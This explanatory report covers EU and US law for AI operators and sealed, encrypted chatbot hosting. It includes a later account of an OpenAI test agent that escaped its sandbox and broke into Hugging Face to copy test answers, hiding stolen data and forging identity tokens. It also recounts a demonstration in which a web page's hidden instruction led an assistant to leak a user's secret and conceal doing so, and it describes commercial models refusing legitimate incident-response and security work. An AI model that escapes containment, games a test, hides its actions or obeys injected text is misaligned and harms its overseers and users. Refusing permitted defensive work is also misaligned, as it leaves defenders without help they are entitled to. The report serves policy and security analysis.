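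The preamble does not require any provider to scan its users' prompts, and Gemma produces text, so this ban hardly affects the four operators. The start-up would need to consider the ban carefully if it added an image generator. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for breaking one of the Act's bans.

The ban does not cover a man who generates abuse images at home, but the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires member states to punish people for producing and possessing the material. It allowed them to exempt realistic images of invented children if the maker kept them solely for his own use, used no real abuse images to produce them, and created no risk of spreading them. European governments could therefore exempt private possession of such images, as the First Amendment required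 in *Anderegg*, and could exempt their production too.

### Controllers, processors and the household exemption in the GDPR

The GDPR's most important role is the *controller*, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A *processor* handles the data on the controller's behalf. Personal data means any information about an identifiable living person, so an account of the quarrel contains the brother's data as well as the writer's.

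The man is exempt when he uses the model on his own laptop, because the GDPR does not apply to "purely personal or household" activity. The EU's Court of Justice interprets this exemption narrowly. In *Ryneš* (2014), it held that a homeowner's security camera was not exempt because it also filmed the street. The man's conversation about his brother stays on a disconnected laptop, but posting it online could bring him within the GDPR.

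Here the legal position does depend on who runs the model, because the exemption does not cover a company that supplies the means for someone's personal activity. If the man types the same account into the start-up's chatbot, he is still exempt, but the start-up is a controller with duties towards him and, at least in principle, towards his brother.

The start-up needs a lawful reason for everything it does with the conversations. It may store them because users want a chat history, but it can't assume that this reason also covers training a new model on them. It must keep them no longer than necessary and let users obtain copies or, in many cases, have them erased. If it wants to scan them for threats, it will probably rely on its "legitimate interests", which it must balance against users' privacy. The GDPR's preamble recognises a legitimate interest in reporting possible crimes to the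 authorities in individual cases. But Article 10 restricts private records of criminal offences, so a permanent file on users whom the software considers dangerous would be risky. The GDPR therefore allows careful monitoring but doesn't require it, and compliance is generally easier for a host that collects less.

The clinic is also a controller, and it handles health data, which has stricter rules. It can use this data to provide care if the people who handle it are bound by professional secrecy, and it will probably have to assess the privacy risks before it starts. Because it hosts the model itself, it doesn't need a contract with an outside host or send patients' notes outside the EU, but its other duties stay the same. A log of staff prompts is personal data about the staff, so the clinic has to tell them about the log and justify how long it keeps it. If patients' data leaks, the clinic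 normally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority.

The cloud company is normally a processor. It may use its customers' prompts only as those customers instruct, under a written contract, and must keep the data secure. If it uses the prompts for its own purposes, such as training a model, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own lawful reason. The same probably applies if it scans prompts to enforce its own rules on misuse. Some customers might prefer no scanning, and a processor that only follows instructions can tell them that it won't scan their prompts unless they instruct it to.

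### Is a chatbot a hosting service under the DSA?

Article 8 of the DSA forbids any general obligation on an *intermediary service* to monitor the information it transmits or stores, or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. This limits legislatures, regulators and courts throughout the EU. They can still order a company to deal with a specific item. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek* (2019), under an earlier law with the same rule, the Court of Justice allowed an order to remove further copies of a defamatory post. Companies can also search voluntarily, and under Article 7 they do not lose their protection from liability just because they looked. The AI Act expressly does not change these rules.

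But Article 8 protects only intermediary services. Of these, a chatbot most resembles *hosting*, which the DSA defines as storing information "provided by, and at the request of" a user. A social network that stores people's posts is a host, but it remains disputed whether a chatbot is one.

The chat history is an argument for classifying the chatbot as a hosting service. The start-up stores the man's messages so that he can open them again next month, just as he could with a document in an online drive. But users come to a chatbot for its answers, which the company's own model writes. The Court of Justice has sometimes classified a mixed service by its main component. In 2017, for example, it held that Uber provided transport rather than a digital intermediary service. A court that took this approach might treat the saved history as a minor feature of a service that generates text.

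Legislators have accepted that at least some AI systems fall under the DSA. The preamble to the original AI Act gives the example of a chatbot that works as a web search engine. The 2026 amendments put the AI Office in charge of AI systems that "constitute" a very large online platform or search engine. Every online platform is a host under the DSA, so the wording implies that an AI system can be one. But a service counts as a platform only if it spreads its users' information to the public, which a private conversation with a chatbot does not do, so the amendments are weak evidence on whether the start-up is a host.

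A reasonable compromise would treat the start-up as the host of what its users write and the author of what its model writes. The start-up would then have the host's protection from liability for a user's illegal text, but not for the model's answers. This compromise fits the wording of the definition quite well, although a court might find it artificial to divide one conversation in two.

The classification matters because of Article 18, which imposes a *duty to report* on hosting services of every size. A host must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities if it becomes aware of information giving rise to a suspicion that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. If a host's reviewers in Europe read an account like Van Rootselaar's and concluded that the user was likely to attack people, the host would have to report it, even if the risk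 was not yet "imminent". This duty is close to the narrow rule that would apply only after a human reviewer has found a threat credible, and it has the same weakness, because a host with no reviewers is unlikely to become aware of such information.

If chatbots are not hosts, Article 18 does not require their operators to report a planned murder, and Article 8 does not stop a national parliament from ordering them to search every conversation for murder plans. Such an order would still have to comply with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In *SABAM v. Netlog* (2012), the Court of Justice found that making a social network filter everything its users stored would not fairly balance copyright against the users' privacy and freedom of information. The result could be different for a law about murder, because preventing murder is a much stronger purpose than protecting copyright.

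The DSA applies to services that companies normally provide for payment, so it doesn't cover the clinic's internal server or the man's laptop. The cloud company is a host when it stores customers' files, which is a standard example of hosting. Its position is less clear when it only runs inference and discards the text, because it then stores nothing at the customer's request. Similarly, the start-up could weaken its claim to be a host by not saving chats. A more private service might therefore have less legal protection against an order to monitor it.

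### Who pays when the software is defective?

The EU has had strict product liability rules since 1985, and the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* notes that they were last updated in 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new directive into national law, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date. The directive defines software as a product, whether a customer downloads it or uses it over the internet, which settles a question still open in the American cases.

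The manufacturer is the first to be held liable for a defect. A company that sells software under its own brand counts as a manufacturer even if others wrote it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses that such a company is liable without fault when an AI agent injures somebody, but not when the agent only loses a customer's money. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as a manufacturer. An importer can be liable if the manufacturer is outside the EU, and a distributor can be liable if it cannot name anyone further up the supply chain.

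Free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial activity" is exempt from the directive. A volunteer who publishes a fine-tuned model is therefore unlikely to be liable under it. If a company builds that model into a commercial product, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for the model's defects. Google's release of Gemma is harder to classify. Google gives the weights away, but it is a business and may hope that they attract customers to its paid services. The directive does not treat information as a product, so an injured person could also have trouble showing that a bare file of weights counts as software.

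The start-up is the obvious defendant if it launches its chatbot in 2027. If the chatbot encourages the man to attack his brother, who is badly hurt, the brother would have to prove that the chatbot was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this caused his injury. A court can presume some of this when the technology makes proof excessively difficult, and can order the start-up to hand over relevant evidence, such as chat logs. The start-up's liability would not be reduced merely because the man also contributed to the harm, whereas defendants in American courts can rely much more on a user's deliberate crime in their defence.

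It would probably argue that the dangerous answer was information. In *Krone* (2021), a newspaper had mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours rather than minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The brother could reply that a newspaper only carries its columnist's advice, while the chatbot's software produces the answers itself. His argument seems stronger, but no court has yet ruled on it under the new directive.

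Control matters more here than in most of the AI Act. A manufacturer can normally escape liability for a defect that arose after it put the product on the market, unless the defect came from an update or a missing safety update while the product was still within its control. The start-up can change its chatbot every day, so it remains responsible for how the chatbot behaves. Google cannot update a file that is already on the man's laptop, so its responsibility is mostly limited to the state of the file when he downloaded it.

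National negligence and contract law govern damage the directive doesn't cover, including most financial loss. The Commission proposed a second directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were divided in October over whether to bring such rules back.

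### The four operators compared

| Operator | AI Act | GDPR | Digital Services Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man at home | No duties for personal use | Exempt for personal use | Outside | Not a manufacturer in any practical sense |
| Clinic, for its staff | Deployer; serious duties only for high-risk uses, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Controller, with strict rules on health data | Outside | Usually just a user; possibly a manufacturer if it builds its own system |
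| Start-up with a public chatbot | Provider; must disclose that it is AI and mark its output | Controller | Disputed; a host cannot face a general monitoring duty but must report threats to life | Manufacturer |
| Cloud company selling access | Few duties for an unmodified model | Usually a processor | Host of stored files; unclear for inference alone | Possibly liable for a faulty component or as a distributor |
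| What the line depends on | Supply under one's own name, professional use and risk | Who decides how to use the data, and whether the use is personal | Storing information for users as a service | Commercial supply and control over the product |

None of the four laws requires any of these operators to search private conversations for signs of violence. How an operator uses the model can affect its legal duties more than where the model runs. If the clinic moved Gemma to the cloud company's servers, it would need a processor contract but would remain a deployer under the AI Act and a controller under the GDPR. If it kept Gemma in its basement but began using it to triage emergency patients, the clinic would have to meet most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements by December 2027.

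The man at home could change his legal position just as much without buying new equipment. If he charged strangers to use his model, he would become a provider, a controller and a manufacturer, and perhaps a host. If he let them use it for free, he could argue that the activity was not commercial, which might keep him outside much of the AI Act and the new liability rules. He would still be handling strangers' personal data, and running a server open to anyone on the internet is very hard to describe as a household activity.

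## Encrypted hosting: when the host cannot read the chats

Some hosts have built services whose conversations their staff cannot read. A start-up with a public chatbot has much the same duties under European law whether or not it can read its users' conversations, and Canada's bill would not distinguish between the two cases either. Under American law, far more depends on what the company knows, both for the duty to report child abuse material and in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits.

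Messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp use *end-to-end encryption*, in which only the devices at the two ends hold the keys and the company relays text it cannot read. This is harder to apply to chatbots because the provider is often one of the ends, as Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) pointed out. The usual solution is a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area of a processor designed to keep the machine's operator from reading its contents. The model runs inside it on unencrypted text.

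### One request, step by step

Suppose the man writes about his brother on an iPhone, and the phone needs a larger model than it can run itself. It sends the request to Private Cloud Compute, a system that Apple announced in 2024. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes roughly these steps:

1. The phone asks for available servers and receives a short list. Each server supplies an *attestation*, a statement signed by its hardware that includes a *measurement*, or digital fingerprint, of the software it is running.
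2. The phone checks the signature and looks for the measurement in a public log of approved software. If either check fails, it sends nothing.
3. The phone encrypts the request to keys that belong to those particular servers. A security chip in each server holds the matching private key and does not release it. If someone had altered the software, the measurement would have changed and the phone would not have used that key.
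4. The request passes through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
5. The server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns an encrypted answer and deletes the data.

The text is therefore briefly readable on a machine that Apple controls, but the design removes the ordinary ways for an employee to read it. The servers have no remote login for engineers and no general logging, and they discard their disk encryption keys at every restart. Apple in effect seals the whole server, while most other services seal a virtual machine running on a server.

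Confer, a chat service from Signal founder Moxie Marlinspike, uses the same basic method to offer open-weight models to the public. According to Particle.news' *Signal Founder Moxie Marlinspike Launches Confer, a Privacy-First AI Chat Service*, it combines attested hardware with encryption keys derived from a passkey, a login credential kept on the user's device. Confer can therefore store chats that only the user can open, whereas Apple keeps nothing after it answers.

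Meta brought the method to a much larger audience on 13 May 2026, when it announced Incognito Chat for WhatsApp and its Meta AI app. Chats disappear when the user leaves them. Christakis and Swire (2026) call Incognito Chat the first mass-market chatbot of this kind in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*. Tinfoil, which runs Gemma for Duck.ai, is a smaller example. For *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025) built a similar system on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor, and found that the method added negligible delay for a model about the size of Gemma 4 31B.

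### What the host still learns, and whom the user must trust

A host that cannot read the chats still handles the traffic. Kakkad and colleagues list prompt lengths, timing, identifiers and billing records as needing separate protection. Confer has to know which accounts pay $35 a month and count the messages of free users, who get 20 a day. Apple learns less, because the phone presents a single-use credential that shows the request is legitimate without identifying the sender.

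The length and timing of messages can also give away some of their content. Chatbots usually send an answer a few words at a time, and researchers have shown that the size and timing of the encrypted packets can be enough to guess a conversation's topic. Anyone watching the network can try this, not only the host, and ordinary chatbots have the same weakness. A service can pad its messages to a standard size or send them in batches, but these measures slow it down or use more bandwidth.

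The user also has to trust whoever signs the attestation. For Private Cloud Compute, that was originally Apple alone, which designed the chips, certified the servers and wrote the software. Trail of Bits, a security firm, objected in *PCC* (2024) that the guarantees are limited because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". Users still have to trust Apple not to certify a server that breaks those guarantees, though they no longer have to trust every Apple engineer. In 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, with processors from Intel and Nvidia. This involves more companies, but according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the most sensitive components need attestations that rely on at least two independent vendors, so no vendor could fake them alone.

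An attestation shows which software is running, but somebody still has to examine that software to determine whether it is safe. Apple gives itself up to 90 days after a release enters the log to publish it for inspection, so a bad version could in principle run for weeks before outsiders saw it. Meta hired two security firms. Christakis and Swire report that one of them found 28 problems, eight of them serious, including a way for server-management software to read protected memory. Meta fixed all eight before launch. Tinfoil (2025) argued that a private ChatGPT would similarly require OpenAI to open its infrastructure to auditors and users, and doubted that the company would want to. The user's own app also needs checking because it handles the text before encrypting it.

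The hardware is also vulnerable. Academic researchers have repeatedly broken trusted execution environments, in one recent case by tapping the connection between a server's processor and its memory. That attack needs physical access to the machine, which distant criminals usually lack but the host or its data centre has. Apple photographs the components of its servers at high resolution before sealing them and fits tamper switches. It also prevents its network from steering a chosen person's requests to a chosen server, so an attacker who opened one server would get only a small random portion of the traffic. The guarantee in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) does not cover attacks based on timing and processor behaviour.

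Shiina and colleagues also show how text can leak through the model's own tools. In their demonstration, a user told a sealed assistant a secret and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to an outside address. The assistant sent it, then replied with only the opening hours. Their system would not have stopped this, but before each disclosure it records the exact content and recipient in a log that the user can read. Logging made the tasks take about 0.5% longer.

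A host that says it "cannot" read the chats could still do so by attacking its own hardware, colluding with a supplier, or releasing different software without anyone noticing. But it cannot read them casually, and it cannot hand over last month's conversations if it never kept a readable copy.

### Computing on text that stays encrypted

Cryptography offers ways to avoid trusting the hardware. With *fully homomorphic encryption*, a server does arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Adding two encrypted numbers produces the encrypted sum, multiplying them produces the encrypted product, and only the user can decrypt the result. Most of a language model's work is addition and multiplication, and programmers can approximate the rest with those two operations, so a server can run the whole model without decrypting the text.

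It is extremely slow. Each multiplication uses up some of an encrypted number's capacity for further arithmetic, and the server has to restore that capacity with an expensive operation called *bootstrapping*. The fastest recent results include those that You, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *TurboFHE*. Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, needed 94.5 seconds to read a prompt of 128 tokens on one H100, and 25.3 seconds on eight. Without encryption, the time depends mainly on how quickly the processor can read the weights from memory. At two bytes per parameter the weights occupy 16 GB, and an H100 reads about 3,350 GB a second:

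16 ÷ 3,350 ≈ 0.005 seconds

94.5 ÷ 0.005 ≈ 19,000 times slower

Real systems don't quite reach that ideal speed, so the true ratio is probably somewhat lower, but it is still in the thousands.

Writing an answer takes much longer than reading a prompt, because the model has to run again for each new token. In most earlier systems, the user's computer decrypted each result, picked the next token and sent it back encrypted. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, kept the whole process on the server, which must choose a token without learning which one it chose. They used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model about 250 times smaller than Gemma 4 31B. On one H100 the prompt took 4,630 seconds and each later token took 544. An answer of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, would therefore take:

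4,630 + (199 × 544) ≈ 113,000 seconds, or 31 hours

Before the improvements, each token took 4,715 seconds, so progress is fast. For Llama-3-8B, the projected bootstrapping time is 0.44 hours per token, even with a very short conversation.

The other approach splits the computation between parties. To share the number 7, the user's device might send 52 to one company and −45 to another. Each company sees only a random-looking number and can do additions on its own share. To multiply, the companies have to exchange many messages, which slows the system down. An earlier system, PUMA, which *FESC* (2026) cites, took about five minutes to produce one token with LLaMA-7B. Privacy depends on the companies never pooling their shares, and a court with authority over both could presumably order them to do so.

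Some newer systems combine encryption with work on the user's own machine. *CipherGenome* (2026) processed 1,024 tokens with a model for DNA sequences in 6.85 seconds, which is almost practical. But it transferred 8.94 MB per token, about 9 GB in all, which would take 12 minutes over a 100 Mbps home connection. Cryptographic methods may already suit a hospital that needs a few overnight results from a small model. For a chatbot that answers while someone waits, sealed hardware is currently the only realistic choice.

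### Safety measures that need no human reader

A sealed host can still train a model, or choose one already trained, to refuse dangerous requests and respond sensibly to a person in distress. This training works as well inside the sealed environment as outside it, and fails in the same cases: a request that could be innocent, a plan presented as fiction, or a long conversation that approaches the harmful question in small steps. The host will be slower to correct these failures because it cannot study the conversations in which they occurred. Confer has a further difficulty because other companies shaped the behavior of the open-weight models it uses.

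The host can also run filters inside the sealed environment. Meta's filters check both prompts and answers, and can block a reply the model would otherwise give. Meta sets the threshold but never sees what was blocked. A filter like this could meet the duty in Bill C-34 to interrupt a user who threatens violence and direct them to a crisis service. But it could not phone the brother or have a person judge whether the threat looked serious.

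Most sealed chat services also don't retain conversations, so their filters miss misuse that shows only across many interactions. OpenAI and Anthropic address this for business customers by searching records that the customer keeps. In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the alerts go straight to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to look. This suits a bank worried about a rogue employee or a stolen password, but it doesn't help when the danger is a lone user, because the alerts would go to him.

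User reports have the same flaw. A WhatsApp user can choose to send Meta a conversation that contains a bad answer, which lets Meta read that exchange. A user frightened by a chatbot's answer might do this, but someone planning a shooting will not. In ordinary messaging, the recipient of a threat can report it, which is one of the main ways encrypted services learn about abuse, but a chatbot conversation has no human recipient to report it.

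A host that cannot read chats can still cap the number of messages, require payment or a phone number, and close an account after a complaint. Caps make large-scale misuse harder, but nothing suggests that the Tumbler Ridge shooter needed many messages a day. Bans depend on recognising people, which OpenAI failed to do when she returned with a second account, even though it could read both. Bans are harder still for services that protect identity well. Apple's single-use credentials prevent it from connecting a request to a person, so they would also prevent it from banning someone for what they asked.

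### What a host owes when it cannot read

A sealed host resembles a private user in that only the user sees the conversation. In most other respects it resembles OpenAI, since it chooses the model and the filters, changes them when it likes, offers the service to strangers and often charges for it. The host has given up control only over what happens after a dangerous message arrives, so if responsibility follows control, it is still responsible for all those choices.

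A host that cannot read the chats should still face claims that its chatbot was badly designed, because a court could decide them by testing the model. A claim that staff failed to warn the police is much weaker, because the host has no reviewers who could have reached a conclusion about the user. Christakis and Swire summarise the result as "no knowledge, no liability", though they expect plaintiffs to argue that a company *should* have known enough to act. They think accountability would have to move to the design stage, when the company sets its filters and trains the model to refuse harmful requests.

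The existing reporting laws produce a similar result. The American duty to report child abuse material begins when a host becomes aware of it, as does the European duty to report threats to life, if that duty applies to chatbots at all. A host that cannot read its chats would still have to act on a conversation that a user submitted or a warning from a relative, but it would learn of far fewer cases than a host with classifiers and reviewers. Current law therefore requires much more of it than of the man running a model on his laptop, who has no duty to report, but less than of a host that reads chats.

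Evidence would be scarce in any lawsuit. Families suing Meta over an Incognito Chat would find no logs at the company and depend on whatever the user had saved on his phone. Lawsuits over a local model would have the same problem, but the defendant would not have profited from the missing conversation.

### The argument about chosen blindness

Should the law let a company reduce its duties by choosing not to see its users' chats? LawAI, a legal research institute, warns that a duty only to report may discourage companies from looking, and compares this with the "Crypto Wars", the political fight over encryption. An encrypted host goes further than one that chooses not to look, because it cannot look. If that reduces its liability, its competitors have a commercial reason to copy it, and a duty written for the whole industry might end up applying only to the few companies careful enough to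 keep monitoring. People could die as a result, since a provider that cannot see a conversation cannot step in to prevent harm, as Christakis (2026) acknowledges in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*

In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A host that cannot read its chats knows that a few of its millions of users are dangerous, but it has no such belief about any particular user. The doctrine therefore fits badly unless a court counts a statistical certainty as knowledge. Few businesses could survive that standard, since even a car-hire company knows that some of its customers will drive drunk.

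Defenders of sealed hosting argue first that it protects users not only from the police but also from thieves, curious employees and lawyers in other people's lawsuits, such as those who obtained 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Companies and users can want this protection for honest reasons, and nearly all users are of no interest to any investigator. Police who suspect a particular person can still search his phone, question his friends and obtain his location records with a warrant. Christakis and Swire note that modern investigators have far more such material than their predecessors did, which weakens the claim that encryption leaves them helpless.

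Both sides made most of these arguments about encrypted messaging years ago. Christakis and Swire give reasons for treating chatbots as a new question and reasons for treating them as the old one. WhatsApp only carries what two people write, whereas a chatbot company's own product writes half of the conversation, and with sealed hardware the company cannot inspect that half. This difference strengthens the case for strict duties over the model's answers. It does much less to justify reading what the user wrote, since a prompt reaches no victim or audience.

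Meta has not settled on one approach to encryption. It withdrew optional end-to-end encryption from Instagram's direct messages on 8 May 2026, days before it announced the sealed chatbot. Meta cited low use, though some outsiders suspected pressure from police and child-safety groups. Steven Anderegg allegedly sent his images to a minor through Instagram. With end-to-end encryption, Meta might have learned of them only if the minor had reported the message.

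If a company encrypted its service so that it could not read the chats, a judge would usually find that it wanted both to protect privacy and to escape liability. It therefore seems more useful to ask whether the company ran filters as good as those on its readable services, tested them on invented conversations, and published the results. Attestation makes some of this unusually easy to check because it lets outsiders confirm which software is running, which they cannot do with an ordinary chatbot. A company that removed its filters when it gave up access to the chats would have a hard time claiming that it only wanted to protect its users. However, publishing the filters lets people practise getting around them.

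The harder proposal is to put a filter inside the encrypted system that sends a conversation out when it detects a serious threat, and otherwise sends nothing. OpenAI has planned something close to this for ChatGPT. In *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), the company described messages that even it could not ordinarily read, with automated detection and a small team of reviewers for threats to life and similar cases. Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, argues more generally in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such technology can improve safety and privacy together. The log that Shiina and colleagues designed would at least let users see afterwards whether the filter had sent out their conversations.

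The difficulty is that, at the error rates in the earlier illustration, the exit would open for about 11,000 innocent people for each future attacker. They would include many who chose a sealed service because they had something painful to say. A legislature could also expand what the filter looks for, which is what opponents of scanning in encrypted messengers have feared most. An exit limited to threats against life, with a public list of triggers and a published count of how often it opened, would be easier to defend than general access for staff. But the service would still be monitored, so the company should not tell its users that nobody else can read what they write.

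## Hugging Face's breach investigation: an organisation that ran its own model

Encrypted hosting can stop a provider's staff from reading a conversation, but the provider still decides what its filters block. In July 2026, such filters stopped Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, from using commercial models to investigate a break-in to its servers, so its staff ran an open-weight model on Hugging Face's own hardware.

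### The break-in

The intruder was an AI agent, a program in which a language model plans and carries out a series of actions by itself. It came from OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack computer systems. The company had reduced the models' usual refusals and left its production filters off to measure their full ability. OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software they used to install packages and reached the internet through it. They guessed that Hugging Face might store solutions to the test and broke in to copy them.

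The agent uploaded a dataset with malicious settings, which made Hugging Face's processing software expose passwords and later run the agent's code. Over the weekend of 11 and 12 July, the agent spread through the internal network. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's technical report by the IT firm noze, traces much of the damage to one stolen credential, which a configuration mistake had given administrator rights over several groups of servers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a timeline covering about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agent opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test, and some records of search queries. Hugging Face found no sign that the agent had altered any public model.

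### What the commercial models would not read

The staff had to find out what the agent had done, which passwords it had accessed, and which of its actions were decoys. They could not read so many events by hand in a reasonable time, and much of the text was unreadable because the agent had compressed its messages, scrambled them with a key and cut them into pieces. It had then left the pieces on ordinary public websites. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only 25% of the stolen secrets, and the staff found four times as many after reproducing the key.

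Hugging Face's investigators first sent the material to commercial models. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that the analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and that the hosts' filters blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company first named the models, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, in its technical report of 27 July, which stated that they "refused a large part of that work" (quoted in Forlini, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, 2026).

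Fable's filter was probably working much as Anthropic had designed it to when it refused these requests, although the refusals seem to conflict with the company's own policy. In early July, about a week before the attack, Anthropic had published a list of what Fable's security filters should and should not block, which Mitchell (2026) reported on 3 July in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. The list classed log analysis, incident response and the reverse engineering of malware as harmless. But it also said that the filters should block malware development and the hidden channels that intruders use to control machines, and the record of an attack is full of both. Anthropic also described a *safety margin*, larger for Fable than for earlier models, within which the filters deliberately block some requests that the company would prefer to allow, so that fewer dangerous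 ones get through. Hugging Face's logs probably fell inside this margin.

Others had similar trouble. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Ng (2026) describes asking two coding tools, one running Fable and the other OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to look for security flaws in his team's own program. Both refused, and the team finished the review with two open-weight models. Andrew Ng campaigns for open models, and Hugging Face's business depends on them, so both have an interest in telling such stories. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads a security research team at IBM, has no such obvious stake. SC Media quotes her complaint that Fable rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post".

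### GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines

The replacement was GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. Hugging Face used a quantized version that NVIDIA (2026) had published on 25 June, two weeks before the attack. This version has an MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change it. The model helped staff unscramble most of the agent's messages, list the stolen credentials, and build a tool for browsing the record. Hugging Face estimates that AI analysis did in hours what would usually take days.

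Few organisations could have improvised this as Hugging Face did, because it had suitable hardware and many people who could run a large model. A small company might have had neither. One reader of the disclosure asked whether a 27-billion-parameter model would be good enough for "the little guys and gals". Another replied that GLM-5.2 itself would run on four "sparks", presumably Nvidia's small desktop AI computers. Neither reader had tested these setups on a real attack.

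The features that helped the defenders also help attackers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that users of Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that attackers ignore guardrails anyway, so defenders need the same capabilities. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), he says that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". His argument is strong for GLM-5.2, which attackers can already download. It is much weaker for a hosted model with abilities that no open model has, because the filters may block help that attackers cannot get elsewhere. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

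### What the hosts offered afterwards

OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives approved security teams fuller use of its models, and urged other defenders to apply. Anthropic had run a similar verification programme since at least April, when Helton wrote about being blocked in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026). In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), published on 21 August, Anthropic promised to widen the programme. The announcement does not mention Hugging Face, which did not state in its own disclosure whether it had applied.

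Vetting helps only teams that applied before they needed the model. It also makes approved accounts a target, since anyone who steals one gets the weaker filters too.

OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs to read its own breach logs* suggests a more precise solution. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology, thinks the host refused because it could not check who was asking. The host could have made a narrow exception if the request had carried verifiable proof that the logs came from Hugging Face's servers and that an authorised team was studying them. The diagnosis is good, but such proof is least reliable during a break-in. The agent had found one of Hugging Face's signing keys and was using it to make valid identity tokens for itself. A proof system would need keys that an intruder with administrator rights could not reach, perhaps held by an outside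 firm.

### Two different reasons to self-host

Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own systems because the filters had blocked its requests. It describes confidentiality as a second benefit, since no attacker data and none of the credentials in the logs left those systems.

An organisation may have only one of these reasons for running its own model, and the hosted remedies differ for each. A zero-retention contract shortens how long the host holds the text, and encrypted inference keeps the host's staff from reading it, but with either one the filters still run and would still have blocked the logs. Trusted access loosens the filters but doesn't improve confidentiality, because the passwords still go to the host. Only a model on the organisation's own hardware deals with both problems.

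A filter can block a prompt only after it reaches the host, so some of the attack data had presumably left Hugging Face's systems before the company changed its approach. Under the retention rules described earlier, Anthropic may also keep a blocked request longer than one it answers. Hugging Face replaced the affected passwords, which made any copies useless, but an organisation can't do the same with a patient's diagnosis or a client's confession. An organisation that holds such records would do better to decide which model to use before anyone enters them into a prompt.

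### Private from the vendor, exposed to the employer

An organisation that runs a model for its staff is their host, and its administrators can log the prompts, the answers, the times, any attached files, and the documents that the model looked up. The chat application stores conversations so that users can reopen them, and the system that checks logins may keep its own record. Backups can preserve both for months after an employee deletes a chat.

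This may leave the employee worse off. Suppose a nurse asks a model how to make a complaint about her manager. A reviewer at OpenAI wouldn't know either of them, but the hospital's administrator may know the manager and can see the question under the nurse's name. Using a commercial service through the hospital's account might not protect her, since business versions often let the customer's administrators export conversations. A personal account on her own phone would give her more privacy from her employer, but pasting in patients' details would reduce the patients' privacy.

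An employer can reduce the exposure and still keep some logs. It might record who used the model and when, but not what they wrote, or require two people to approve any reading of a conversation. It could also run the model on sealed hardware to keep out its own administrators, but it would then have trouble investigating misuse. European data protection law limits such logs, as in the clinic's case, while American law generally gives employers more freedom on systems they own.

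An administrator who reads a worrying message can probably judge it better than a stranger at an AI company could. If the man who quarrelled with his brother had typed his account at work, someone in the building would know him and could ask how he was. That is a reason to expect more of an employer that happens to see a threat, but it does little to justify making employers look for threats, because it is more intrusive to be read by someone who knows you, and the reader may be able to have the man sacked.

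### What no one outside is watching for

The organisation also takes over work that a commercial host would have done. It must decide who gets an account, install security updates, close accounts when people leave, and notice misuse. Courts generally hold employers liable for harm that staff cause in the course of their work. A firm that runs the model itself will find it hard to blame a vendor for the lack of a filter. It probably can't recover much from the developer either, because the MIT licence offers the software "as is", without a warranty.

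OpenAI's part in the incident shows how much this oversight can matter. OpenAI was also running its own models on its own machines for its own staff, with the normal safeguards off, and it monitored this experiment less closely than it monitors its hundreds of millions of outside users. In its August technical report, OpenAI concluded that its production guardrails would have detected the attack on Hugging Face as unsafe. The company said in July that its security team discovered the activity internally, but Forlini cites a Reuters report that it learned of its models' role only after Hugging Face went public, three days after the attack ended.

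A commercial host also sees many customers at once. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) described people it had caught abusing its models between December 2025 and August 2026. If a criminal uses stolen passwords at ten companies, a shared host might connect the ten cases, while a company with its own server would see only its own. The drawback is that the host has to examine what all its customers do.

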